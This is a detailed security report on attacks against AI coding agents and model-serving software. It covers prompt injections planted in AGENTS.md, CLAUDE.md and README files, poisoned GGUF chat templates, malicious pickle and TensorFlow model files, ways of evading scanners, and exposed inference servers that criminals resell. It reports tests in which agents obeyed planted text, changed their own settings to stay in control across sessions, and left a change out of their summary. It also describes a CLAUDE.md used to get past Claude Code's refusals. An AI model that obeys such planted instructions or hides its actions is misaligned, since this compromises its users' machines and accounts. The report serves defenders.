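A coding agent can act on the same text by running commands. The operating system attributes those commands to the agent, a program the user installed and approved long ago, and not to the download. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* takes its title from this gap. The title exaggerates a little, because a planted file does nothing until someone starts an agent in its folder and the model follows the instructions.

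A web page can start a download without a click and choose the file's name and contents. David reports that journalists at BleepingComputer tried the researchers' demonstration page and received an AGENTS.md file with harmless text. Chrome, Edge and Firefox show a notification but save such files to Downloads by default without asking. Brave asked for approval. A person at the screen could notice the notification, but probably nobody will if a coding agent is browsing on its own.

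The attack still requires someone to start an agent in the Downloads folder. Gal Weizman, a researcher at Forever Security, told BleepingComputer that people do this to tidy the folder or to work on something they have just downloaded. Forever Security found that about half of its customers run a coding agent there, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* adds that Claude Code had started from that folder more than 1,300 times. These numbers are hard to interpret because a customer may be a whole company, counted even if only one employee did this once, and 1,300 starts could be a large or tiny share of all sessions. Forever Security also sells monitoring for AI agents, and Cornelißen and David both note that nobody has independently checked its figures.

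### The file on the customer's machine

The case began when Forever Security's software stopped a coding agent from installing `function-color`, an npm package already known to be malicious. Weizman and his colleague Omer Samet traced the instruction to install it to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent had started its session. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, with the instruction near the end.

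This happened on a customer's computer, but the software blocked the installation before any code ran. Nobody knows how the file got there. The researchers showed in the laboratory that a web page could have delivered it, but so could a message or a downloaded archive. One file on one machine is evidence that somebody tried the method, but not evidence of a campaign.

It is also unclear what the package would have done on macOS. David notes that `function-color` belongs to MALFEX, a campaign that delivers malware to Windows systems, but the planted file started the installation with a program that exists only on macOS. The attacker may have been testing the method with whatever malicious package was available. npm has since removed the package, which makes this file much less dangerous, but another attacker could plant a similar file that names a different package.

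### How often the agents complied

Weizman and Samet ran the attacker's file unchanged in an isolated virtual machine. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, when the researchers opened Codex in the folder and gave it any task, it first changed its own settings and then installed the package. It ran the planted command in more than 90% of attempts.

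Codex ignores an AGENTS.md in a folder it doesn't trust, but it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there, so a user who had never started Codex in Downloads would have some protection the first time. Most of the tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once. The 90% figure therefore measures how often Codex ran a command from a planted file, not how much damage the malware would have done.

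Codex refused a short request to install the package but complied when the same request came inside a 13-kilobyte document of dull guidelines. The models in the New York ransomware experiment also mostly accepted tasks that looked routine. The planted file also contained an instruction to start a second Codex session in permission-bypass mode. Defenders can search command histories for the option that enables this mode, `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`.

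To test whether the problem was limited to Codex, the researchers wrote their own CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, with a different aim. They found Claude much harder to fool.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the file | An unknown attacker | The researchers |
| Harmful change to settings | Adds a server that Codex starts at launch | Sends Claude Code's requests to the researchers' server |
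| Success rate | Planted command ran in over 90% of attempts | Change made in about 50% of tests; code ran in the same session in about 20% |
| Later sessions affected | All, in any folder | Those started in the same folder |

Claude Code normally sends its requests to Anthropic, and each request carries the user's login token. After the settings change, the researchers' server received the token. They used it to access Anthropic's service as the victim, taking over the account without running any code on the victim's machine.

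The server could also reply in place of Claude, and the agent harness carried out the tool calls in these replies because it couldn't distinguish them from Claude's. In most tests, the researchers would have had to wait for the next session before they could send such replies. In about a fifth of tests, Claude Code followed an instruction to start a helper agent, which connected to the new server immediately.

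The two success rates don't show which agent is safer, because the files had different authors and goals. Help Net Security also gives percentages without the number of attempts. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve a change like this one, so the risk depends partly on how carefully the user reads the prompt. Playtech's *Un simplu fișier descărcat de pe internet poate transforma ChatGPT Codex* cautions that the attack won't work against every installation, because success depends on configuration and permissions.

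In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research group, planted a note in a README, the introductory text file that comes with most software projects. The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026) reports that the researchers asked Claude Code and Codex to test the project's security, with both in modes that let them approve commands they judge safe. The agents followed the note and ran a disguised program. The researchers had written the attack for one Claude model, and it worked unchanged on two others and on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* reports on separate tests in which agents sent out sensitive data in up to 85% of cases.

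These were also laboratory tests, but they affect the choice of remedy. If agents stopped reading AGENTS.md automatically, an attacker could still put instructions in a README, which has no special authority over an agent, or in any other file the agent was likely to open.

### How one change affects later sessions

Persistence is an intruder's ability to keep access after a session ends or a computer restarts. The Oak Ridge script achieved it by creating a startup service, but an attacker can instead change a coding agent's settings.

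In the Codex case, the planted AGENTS.md led the agent to edit `~/.codex/config.toml`, which holds its settings for the whole computer. The new entry was labeled as a server of project tools, a kind of add-on that Codex starts when it launches, but it ran the attacker's command. Each later session would run that command again, even in a project the developer had written alone and checked carefully. Deleting the AGENTS.md would not remove the entry.

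The attacker therefore needs the model to comply only once. After that, the harness reads the settings and starts the server without involving the model, just as it would run a hook. A better-trained model would be more likely to refuse the first request, but it would offer no protection if the entry was already in the settings.

Criminals already plant entries in coding agents' settings. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, reports that worms of the Shai-Hulud family, which infect software packages, have added session-start hooks to Claude Code's settings and similar tasks to VS Code's. These entries are outside the infected package, so they can remain after it is removed. The malware writes the settings directly, so these attacks don't depend on a model following planted instructions.

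An instruction file also has a lasting effect, because the agent reads it at the start of every session. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, a Finnish summary of a report by the security company Check Point, describes a single operator's intrusion into nine Mexican government agencies. Claude Code refused to help until the operator put instructions for penetration testing, the authorised testing of a system's defences, in a CLAUDE.md file, which all later sessions followed. Over 34 sessions, the operator's 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands. The operator was misusing their own agent, not a victim's, but the case shows that a single file can change an agent's behaviour across many sessions. A poisoned chat template could have a similarly lasting effect on a local model.

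Forever Security's researchers advise anyone who finds a planted file to replace the login token, check the agent's settings for unfamiliar servers and addresses, and treat any computer on which `function-color` was installed as compromised.

### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic should change anything

Weizman and Samet argue that "there is nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. The two companies have taken much the same position on related reports.

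In a laboratory attack, NVIDIA researchers wrote a malicious code library for the Go programming language. When a developer's project installed the library inside the working environment of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the library wrote an AGENTS.md file there. Following the instructions in that file, Codex added a five-minute delay to the developer's program and left the change out of its summary. OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised library.

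OpenAI's answer resembles Google's reasoning about Gemini Nano. A malicious library can already run code, so the attacker gains little by also planting instructions, except perhaps a better chance of hiding the change from reviewers. OpenAI's argument doesn't cover the Downloads case, because a website that saves a text file can't run code on the visitor's machine without the agent.

Anthropic's position is clearest in its reply to another Forever Security report, on the web browsers built into coding tools. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft declined the findings because their products ask developers whether they trust a folder before working in it. OpenAI had not answered by the end of October. Weizman objected that an agent is unusable in a folder the user doesn't trust, so "everyone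 just hits 'Trust'".

The Downloads folder poses a further difficulty because its contents change all the time. A user might approve it in March, when it contains nothing dangerous, and a website could add an AGENTS.md file in October. The user's approval can't reasonably cover a file that didn't exist yet.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both fixed narrower problems. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic released three patches in six months against attacks that used Claude Code's configuration files. ETN describes earlier flaws, since fixed, that let a project's settings run a command or redirect a session to an attacker's server. Forever Security's test also redirected a Claude Code session to an attacker's server, but it did so by asking the model to make the change. Backslash Security demonstrated a different AGENTS.md attack on Codex and reports that Codex no longer accepts that payload.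 Backslash considers the underlying weakness unfixed because the agent's safety checks still depend on the mode it runs in.

The claim that there is nothing to patch is therefore too strong. An agent could refuse to treat Downloads as a project, or ask again when an instruction file is new. It could also check the label that browsers put on downloads, as Word does before running macros. These measures would make it harder for a website to plant instructions in a folder the user already trusts. They wouldn't stop an attack through a README or a project copied with Git, the usual tool for sharing code, because Git doesn't add the label.

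### Attacks on the agent's plugins and extensions

Plugin4Shell, which the security company AIR Security disclosed in September 2026, was an ordinary software flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Plugins add functions to these agents, and a marketplace can pin a plugin to one reviewed version by recording a hash, a short code calculated from its contents. According to Trent, the agents requested the pinned version but never checked that the code they received matched it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore deliver different code while the agent reported a correct installation. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so a harmless plugin could have become malicious without any action by the user. AIR Security built working demonstrations, but Trent describes no attack on real users. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed the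 flaw, Microsoft had not yet released a fix for Copilot at the time of disclosure, and Google retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. The vendors could fix Plugin4Shell by adding the missing check because, unlike a planted AGENTS.md, it did not depend on the model following instructions.

The tampered Claude Code extension of 29 October 2026 had real victims, but it is a borderline case of living off the land, because the attackers replaced a trusted component with malware under its genuine name and publisher and didn't need Claude to do anything. In the Downloads case, by contrast, Codex was the unmodified program that OpenAI had released. Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, and Cursor, in its notice, both place the tampered extension on Cursor's own marketplace. Help Net Security first placed it on Open VSX, and later added a security researcher's objection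 to reports that the Open VSX version was affected. The attackers had added code to the front of the genuine extension that ran as soon as the editor loaded the file. It installed a key for remote login and opened a connection to the attackers' server that continued after the editor closed. Uninstalling the extension removed neither. On many Macs the key was useless, because a mistake in the attackers' script left remote login switched off.

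## Model files that misuse the software that loads them

Attackers can misuse the programs that load AI models much as they misuse a coding agent by planting an AGENTS.md, because both are built to act on the files they read. A file shared as a model usually holds more than weights. Depending on the format, the loading program may run code from the file, carry out operations listed in it, or use a script in it to assemble the model's input. The attacker needs no prior access to the victim's system, because the victim downloads the model, often from Hugging Face, and opens it with ordinary software.

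### Pickle files run code as they load

Pickle, Python's format for saving objects, stores a trained model as a list of instructions for rebuilding the nested objects that make it up. Loading the file carries out those instructions in order. Some of them fetch a Python function by name and call it, because Python can rebuild certain objects only that way. The format doesn't restrict which functions can be called, so an attacker can write a file that starts a program or opens a network connection when loaded. This code runs with the victim's permissions, before the model is used.

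*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) traces the pickle format's popularity in machine learning to PyTorch, which adopted it in 2018. Developers knew about the risk but wanted a compact format that could save almost any object. Hugging Face began checking uploads for unsafe code in November 2021 and later added a scanner from the security company Protect AI. Protect AI found more than 3,000 malicious files on the site in 2024, according to OODA Loop's *Hackers Have Uploaded Thousands Of Malicious Files To Hugging Face Repository* (2024). Attackers passed off one model as the work of the genomics company 23andMe, and its hidden code searched for Amazon cloud passwords. It was downloaded thousands of times before anyone noticed.

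Model files that misuse the software that loads them still turn up on Hugging Face. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes models, which the security company ReversingLabs named nullifAI, that opened a reverse shell on the victim's machine. In March 2026 someone uploaded a model that did the same, disguised as Alibaba's well-known Qwen2. A researcher discovered it three days later, and it is no longer on the site, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*.

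In May 2026, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described two weight files that ran shell commands when PyTorch loaded them in a controlled test. The files also read sensitive files, collected environment variables and connected to outside servers. Hugging Face's scanner had already flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it, so the remaining protection depended on users reading the warning.

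### TensorFlow models built from legitimate operations

TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, stores a model as a graph of operations together with its weights. Most of the operations are arithmetic, but some read files, write files or send data over a network, as programs that train models often need to. An attacker can add such operations to a model that otherwise works normally, and TensorFlow will run them when the model computes an answer. Among the attacks on model files, this one is closest to living off the land, because the functions it misuses are already part of the victim's framework.

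Zhu and colleagues presented this method, which they called TensorAbuse, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes their four demonstrations, all laboratory attacks. One model read a private file, such as a login key, and sent it to a server. Another revealed the victim's IP address. A third created a Python file that took the place of widely used libraries, so that other programs would load the attacker's code. The last added the attacker's key to the machine's list of keys accepted for remote login. Oesch and colleagues cite TensorAbuse as a further danger of AI software on ordinary machines, and note that a model could use it to send out data or receive an intruder's orders.

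A defender who lists a model's operations and rejects any that open files would catch only careless attackers, according to *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026). TensorFlow's standard operations for reading and writing files are easy to spot, so the researchers looked for functions that can reach files or the network even though that is not their obvious purpose. TensorFlow has thousands of functions, and only some of them end up in a saved model, so the researchers built a system of AI agents to search the library for the ones an attacker could use.

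Unlike a pickle file, a TensorAbuse model does nothing harmful until someone runs it. That gives a defender a little more time, but probably not much protection, since people download models to run them.

### Chat templates that add hidden instructions

A GGUF file normally runs no code of its own when a runtime loads it. The software security company JFrog knows of one public exception, a flaw in old versions of llama-cpp-python, a library for using llama.cpp from Python. The flaw let a chat template run Python code during loading. Versions from 0.2.72 on do not have it, and neither does Ollama.

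An attacker can do harm without such a flaw, because the template determines what text the model receives. Templates are small programs written in the Jinja language and can contain conditions, so an attacker can make one add a sentence only when the last message includes a certain phrase. The model receives that sentence along with the genuine instructions and has no reliable way to tell them apart.

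Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described the method in July 2025. In its demonstration, the model's page on Hugging Face showed a clean template while the GGUF file contained a modified one, so reading the page would not reveal the change. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) reports a larger laboratory test with 18 models and four inference engines. The attacker doesn't need to take part in training the model or control the victim's servers. Filters that check the user's message miss the template's added text because the template inserts it after they run.

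A poisoned template resembles a planted instruction file such as AGENTS.md, but it applies to every conversation with the model rather than only to agents started in one folder. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* points out that it also affects everyone who uses the model file, including people who trust the weights and never look at the metadata. An intruder with access to a running model server can rewrite a template there without publishing a file.

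### The five models that Malspark found

Until late 2026 the evidence for poisoned templates came mainly from researchers. On 27 November Malspark, a small security project, reported finding them in real attacks. Düzgün had scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face the day before. In that scan Düzgün analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Five GGUF models from two accounts were malicious.

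| | Mir2k | timdedid |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two "uncensored" models | Three identical copies of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters |
| First uploads | 22 and 24 November | 21 and 22 November |
| Downloads by 27 November | 1,946 | 482 |
| Malware in the file | A Windows trojan after the weights | None |
| Text added by the template | An instruction to begin every answer with a PowerShell command | If the user's message contains "What is", a false system instruction to download and run a script |
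| Who has to act | A person who runs the command | An agent with access to PowerShell |

#### Mir2k

The beginning of a GGUF file lists where each tensor, or block of weights, starts and how long it is. Runtimes such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read those blocks and ignore everything else. Mir2k put a complete Windows program after the last block, where it didn't affect the model or trigger a warning. In one file, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the other, the program was compressed, which removed the byte patterns that scanners search for.

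The templates were clean at first. Mir2k replaced them on 26 November and again about nine hours later. The new text was a system message in French instructing the model to begin each answer with one fixed line of PowerShell. Running that line would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. ThreatRoundup reports that the first version of the line looked for the file at a fixed location in the Downloads folder, and the second searched the user's whole profile. The operator had presumably realised that people keep their models in different places.

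Because the account changed the template late, anyone who examined it in the first days would have found nothing wrong. The account had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected soon, such as Qwen4-27B. It could have filled them when people started searching for those names.

The trojan calls itself ollie, a name easily mistaken for part of Ollama. About 10.25 of its 11.47 megabytes are a copy of the Tor client, which it uses to reach its operator, according to Faisal (2026) in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. It can record keystrokes, the screen and the webcam, and it mines the cryptocurrency Monero when the computer is idle. It also takes passwords saved in Chrome, Edge and Brave, although Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that it can't read entries protected by Chrome's newer App-Bound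 encryption. It marks its own process as critical to Windows, so ending it crashes the computer. Cornelißen therefore advises people who suspect an infection to disconnect the machine and leave the process running.

#### timdedid

The template in the timdedid files checked whether the user's latest message included "What is" and, if so, inserted a block that looked like a system instruction, directing any agent with a PowerShell tool to download a script from a WordPress site and run it in a hidden window. The files themselves contained no trojan. ThreatRoundup describes the site as compromised. Düzgün could not recover the script, and nobody has reported what it would have done.

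Many questions begin with "What is", so the trigger would be common in ordinary chat. It is less common in the tasks people give agents, such as fixing a bug or sorting files, so someone who tested the model with a few such tasks might never have set it off.

### Why someone has to act

Loading any of the five models does not infect the system. With a pickle file, the victim's software runs the attacker's code, but with these models it only passes text to the model, and text does no harm until a person or a program acts on it.

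For Mir2k to succeed, the user had to have a copy of the file with the later template and use Windows. The model had to follow the added instruction and reproduce the command exactly, and the user then had to copy it into PowerShell and run it. This could have worked, because people who experiment with local models are used to running commands that a chatbot suggests. But a model that starts a recipe or a poem with a line of PowerShell looks broken, and some users would have become suspicious. The command also extracted its data from the largest GGUF file in the user's profile, so it would presumably have failed for anyone who had a larger model there.

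The timdedid attack didn't need to fool a person, but it could work only if someone had connected the model to an agent harness with a PowerShell tool and the model requested that tool. The harness then had to allow the command, either because a person approved it or because the agent was running in a permission-bypass mode. Few people would run a serious agent with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which is a poor choice for long tasks, but the attack needed only one tool call, which even a small model can often manage.

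Both attacks therefore end with familiar Windows tools. The model file contains the instruction or the hidden program, and PowerShell carries out the remaining steps. Defenders who record PowerShell activity may notice these steps, even if they know nothing about model formats.

### Why downloads are not victims

The title of Malspark's report puts the number of victims at more than 2,400, but Düzgün explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person may download a file several times, and automated systems download models too. Some of the downloads may have come from researchers.

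The number of downloads that could have led to an infection is smaller still. The 482 downloads of the timdedid models contained no trojan, although Faisal's headline attributes one to all five models. The other 1,946 did, but copies downloaded before 26 November lacked the instruction to print the command, so they had nothing to start the trojan. The published figures do not separate downloads before that date from later ones, and nobody has reported a confirmed infection.

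The figure of 2,428 isn't quite an upper limit, though Faisal treats it as one. A later check put the total at 2,807, and neither figure includes copies on other sites. Nobody knows how many computers were infected, and it could be very few.

Another case from 2026 shows that download counts can be unreliable. In May a repository that carried malware and imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model for finding personal data, reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. It had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. The security company HiddenLayer, which found it, considered those figures "almost certainly artificially inflated" to make the repository look trustworthy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*.

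### The removal

Düzgün listed all five models as online on 27 November. Faisal reported that by the next day Hugging Face had disabled them for breaching its content policy. Cornelißen checked through Hugging Face's API on 29 November and found all five repositories disabled.

On the same day, Ollama's public library still offered a timdedid model, and its page showed 173 downloads. Cornelißen did not download the model but found that its SHA-256 hash matched the one Malspark had published. Disabling a repository also does not remove copies that people already have on their computers or in a company's internal model store. Searching for the published hashes finds those copies even if someone has renamed them.

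### What a safer format prevents

Safetensors files store tensors and no executable code, so loading one cannot trigger a pickle attack. The loader also rejects a file unless its listed tensors fill it exactly, so an attacker can't append a program, as Mir2k did with a GGUF file.

Safetensors does not protect against poisoned templates, because its models also use templates, stored in a separate file such as `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja`. 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, reports the same warning from the security company Spectrum Security. An attacker could reproduce the timdedid attack with a Safetensors model by editing that one text file. Attackers can also hide data in a Safetensors model's weights. *EvilModel* (2021) showed that a 178-megabyte image-recognition model could hold 36.9 megabytes of malware while losing less than 1% of its accuracy. The attacker still needs separate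 code to extract the malware, as with a payload hidden in an ONNX file.

The imitation of OpenAI's model came with instructions to run a script that supposedly prepared the model but downloaded a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The attack didn't depend on the model's format, so a user who checked only the format would have seen nothing wrong. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) lists six more repositories with a similar script, five of which had "GGUF" in their names.

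Replacing pickle would still remove the most direct of these attacks, but the change is slow. Since version 2.6, PyTorch by default loads only weights and the few object types they need. Liu and colleagues found that NeMo, Nvidia's toolkit for building AI models, turns this protection off because its models wouldn't load otherwise. They also reported two unsafe ways of loading NeMo files. Nvidia fixed one and put off fixing the other for a year, saying a fix would make the software unusable. The developers of Keras, a library that works with TensorFlow, patched a similar problem. The developers of TorchServe, a program for running PyTorch models as a service, said the one in their software was an intended feature.

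### What scanners miss

Until that changes, users depend on scanners that look for dangerous functions in pickle files. Liu and colleagues tested four, including the two that Hugging Face used. They studied how five machine-learning libraries load models and found 22 routes that end with loading a pickle file. The file may, for instance, be compressed, in an archive, or in an archive within another archive. They put an obviously malicious pickle at the end of each route, and all four scanners missed it on 19 of the 22.

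The average user is less exposed than that result suggests. Twelve of the 22 routes are six compression methods, each counted once alone and once inside a NeMo archive. Scanners at least partly covered three routes, including the two most ordinary ones, a plain pickle and a pickle in a zip archive. PyTorch files are normally zip archives of this kind. An attacker who spreads an ordinary PyTorch file to many people would therefore have to get past a scanner, but one who targets NeMo users might not. The researchers also found nine ways to make a scanner stop with an error while the library still loaded the file, and seven of them worked against all four products.

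Most scanners use a denylist, a list of functions known to be dangerous. Python and its popular libraries contain many harmless-looking functions that call a dangerous one internally. With an analysis program and a language model, the researchers also found 133 such functions that an attacker could use in ordinary files. Protect AI's scanner missed 89% of them, and the other three scanners missed nearly all. Maintainers can add these functions to a denylist, but they have to find each one first.

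An allowlist permits only functions known to be safe, so its maintainers don't have to keep up with newly found dangerous ones, as they would with a blocklist. But new libraries keep needing functions that aren't on the list. PickleBall, a tool that builds a separate allowlist for each library, still flagged 20.2% of harmless models. Hugging Face's scanner uses both kinds of list and leaves users to judge functions that are on neither. Liu and colleagues doubt that this works, since people who see many needless warnings stop reading them.

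The tests used 2025 scanner versions, and Protect AI has since updated its product in response to some of the findings, so the exact percentages are out of date. The underlying problem remains because the scanner and the library are different programs that may read the same file differently.

#### Templates

Poisoned templates pass Hugging Face's checks for malware and unsafe loading because they are valid templates that use the template language as intended, according to the security company NeuralTrust. Faisal reports that antivirus products and pickle scanners did not flag the live Malspark files either. Some files may also be too large to scan. Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, according to documentation that Cornelißen cites, and a model with 9 billion parameters, such as the larger Mir2k upload, takes up about 4.5 gigabytes even at four bits per weight.

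Düzgün has released gguf-radar, a free tool that checks the template and the end of the file without running anything. It can also write a clean copy with unchanged weights. Cornelißen wrote about the tool when it was two days old and hadn't tested it. *Canary*, which also reads templates without running them, reports 24 malicious ones in about 185,000 GGUF models and no false positives. Düzgün's scan of 226,310 GGUF repositories found five malicious models. The projects worked at different times and may define "malicious" differently, so neither number is a reliable estimate of how common the attack is. Neither count includes pickle files, so Hugging Face may have had malicious models beyond the five Düzgün found.

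A rule that searches templates for PowerShell commands would have caught both of Malspark's campaigns. Other poisoned templates would be harder to recognise, because many legitimate templates also contain instructions to the model, such as a sentence telling it to be helpful. An attacker could add an instruction that steers the model toward a particular website or a less secure way of writing code. Deciding whether such an instruction is malicious requires judging its purpose. People who convert models to GGUF also change templates to work around bugs, so a difference from the original doesn't prove an attack.

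#### Watching what a model does

Newer research tries to avoid having to read every file format correctly by monitoring the program that loads the model. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* describes a monitor called RE-MOAT, which detected all four TensorAbuse demonstrations during inference. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) also proposes detecting malicious models at run time. This approach suits attacks that open files or connections, however the attacker packaged them. But the model has to run before the monitor can detect anything, so it should be tested on an isolated machine. A model that acts maliciously only on a particular input might also pass a short test.

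Such a monitor would have detected little in the Malspark cases, because the runtime loaded the weights and produced text as it does for any model, and the harmful act happened later in PowerShell. A more direct defence is to replace the template. Administrators who use llama.cpp can do this by supplying a reviewed template through the `--chat-template-file` option, which ThreatRoundup recommends for teams. With a Mir2k file, the trojan would still be on the disk, but the model would no longer receive the instruction to print the command.

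Recording the files' hashes would have alerted a company that Mir2k had changed its models on 26 November, but would not have revealed that the first version, with its clean template, already contained the trojan.

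## Inference servers taken over through their own interfaces

The attackers behind the poisoned GGUF files had to wait for someone to download a model. An attacker who finds an inference server open to the internet doesn't have to wait, because the server accepts requests from anyone who can connect. Criminals have exploited such servers to resell the computing power and to mine cryptocurrency.

### How a private server becomes reachable

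An owner can open Ollama to other machines by setting the variable `OLLAMA_HOST` to 0.0.0.0. Ollama then listens on every network connection the computer has, not only on the loopback address. The Italian site TecnoAndroid says some guides recommend this setting so that people can use the model from a phone or laptop. Another common reason, according to Fishbein, is that the chat program may run in a container, an isolated environment with its own network address, and can't reach the computer's loopback address from there.

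On a home network, the change usually opens the model only to devices on that network, because the router blocks outside connections unless the owner opens a port. On a rented cloud server with a public address, it can open the model to the whole internet unless a firewall blocks the connection.

Like Ollama, other model servers often run without a login. LocalAI, which also handles images and speech, leaves its login off by default. vLLM, which companies use to serve models to many people, checks for a key only if the operator sets one. By contrast, n8n, a tool for automating office work, requires an account on new installations.

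### What a stranger can do

*Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026), a report by the company Oasis Security, lists what Ollama's interface allows, all of which exists for the owner's convenience.

| What the owner uses it for | What a stranger can do with it |
|---|---|
| Sending the model a prompt | Run their own work on the owner's hardware |
| Listing models and reading their settings | Read the standing instructions and chat templates |
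| Creating or changing a model | Put an altered model in place of the original |
| Downloading a model | Fill the disk, or install a model of their choice |
| Publishing or deleting models | Publish under the owner's account, or delete the owner's models |
| Looking up the signed-in account | Learn the username, or the computer's name and public key |

The Oak Ridge script could use only the models already on the victim's machine. An attacker who can install models on a server doesn't have that limit. If the owner's model refuses a request, the attacker can have the server download any uncensored model its hardware can run.

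Some servers also give access to paid models. A gateway such as LiteLLM puts an organisation's accounts with several providers behind one address and adds the right key to each request. If the gateway has no login, a stranger can use those accounts without seeing a key. Fishbein found gateways that showed their list of models to anyone, including one with 35 models. She takes each list as proof that the keys behind it work, but a gateway can also return a list that its operator typed in, so some of those keys may not have worked.

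### Counting exposed servers

*Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026 by SentinelOne's research group SentinelLABS with the internet-scanning company Censys, is a survey of exposed Ollama servers. It covers 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries, made over 293 days.

The total is higher than the number of servers open at any one time. Thirty-six percent of the hosts appeared only once, while 13%, or about 23,000, appeared in more than 100 observations and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. Home connections often change their internet address, so one computer may also count as several hosts if the researchers told hosts apart by address. A criminal who wanted reliable access would be more interested in the 23,000, or in a group of about 5,000 capable hosts that were online 87% of the time on average.

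Most of these hosts could run only modest models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of hosts, and most models used weights compressed to 4 bits. SentinelLABS expects criminals to use such servers for high-volume work, such as spam and phishing emails. At least 201 hosts already had standing instructions for the model to drop its safety rules.

SentinelLABS also found that over 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, but this doesn't establish its conclusion that these systems can run code and operate other software. In Ollama, the label means that the model can produce tool calls. An agent harness still has to carry them out, and when a stranger sends the request, the tool call goes back to the stranger's own program. SentinelLABS's example of an attacker requesting a company's internal documents is realistic if the exposed program is an assistant connected to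 those documents, but not if it is a bare model server, which has no access to them.

Fishbein's scan, carried out with Eran Segal of the security company Kodem and published in June 2026, covered more kinds of software but far fewer machines. They examined about 4,500 hosts across eleven AI platforms and found open instances of all eleven. The table gives results for five of them.

| Software | Login by default | What the scan found |
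|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp's server | None | 59% of hosts open; about 37% also revealed that someone was using them at that moment |
| LocalAI | Off | 55% open; about 24% could pass requests to paid services using the owner's keys |
| ComfyUI, for generating images | None | Open hosts had about 4.3 terabytes of graphics memory between them, and 95% revealed earlier jobs |
| vLLM | Only if the operator sets a key | The same search turned up unprotected gateways to paid models |
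| Jan, a desktop chat program | None once the user turns its server on | Two genuine hosts, both offline a week later |

The percentages describe hosts that could be found from the internet. A server that listens only on the loopback address never appears in such a scan, so the 59% doesn't measure how many llama.cpp users have exposed their servers. Servers open only to an office network don't appear either, although an attacker could use them from any compromised computer in that office.

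#### The LocalAI hosts

Fishbein found signs of an earlier intrusion on 14 LocalAI hosts. Their model lists contained machine-generated names, each made up of a timestamp from late March or early April 2026 and a label from nuclei, a widely used program that tests servers for known flaws. LocalAI can install a model from a web address, and the names match an automated attempt to run code on the server by supplying a malicious address. The same small Italian-language model appeared on every affected host, apparently as a test that the attempt had worked.

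Fishbein calls these hosts actively compromised. The evidence for automated tampering is good, but what happened afterward is unknown. Whoever did it left the names in place, which she thinks makes an experienced attacker less likely. A careless researcher testing for the flaw could also have left similar traces. The 14 hosts were about 21% of the LocalAI servers she confirmed, so that percentage is based on fewer than 70 machines. Owners can check for these traces by opening `/v1/models` on the server and looking for names that begin with `nuclei-rce-` or `rce_`.

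If the intruders had only sent prompts, the model list would look normal, so scans are a poor way to measure abuse. Scans also can't reliably identify a server's owner. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the hosts it studied, depending on the method, which would make those owners hard to find and warn.

### Reselling other people's servers

In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) observed attackers through honeypots, which are decoy servers that record what visitors do. Their company, Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day.

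Cohen and Fogel describe a three-stage trade in access to AI models. First, bots search the internet for open model servers. Machines connected to a site called silver.inc then test the servers by trying placeholder keys, listing the models and checking the quality of the answers. Finally, silver.inc sells access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price. It advertises on Discord and Telegram and accepts cryptocurrency and PayPal. An administration page on the site displayed a greeting with the name "Hecker", an alias that Cohen and Fogel connect to an earlier service.

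The honeypots are strong evidence that people look for these servers and test them quickly, but weaker evidence of how the scanning and testing are connected. The tests from silver.inc came two to eight hours after public scanning activity, and Cohen and Fogel say its operators may have run their own scanners or read other people's results. They say attackers use Shodan and Censys, search services for internet-connected machines that security researchers rely on too. Censys supplied the data for the survey of exposed Ollama servers and may also help criminals find them.

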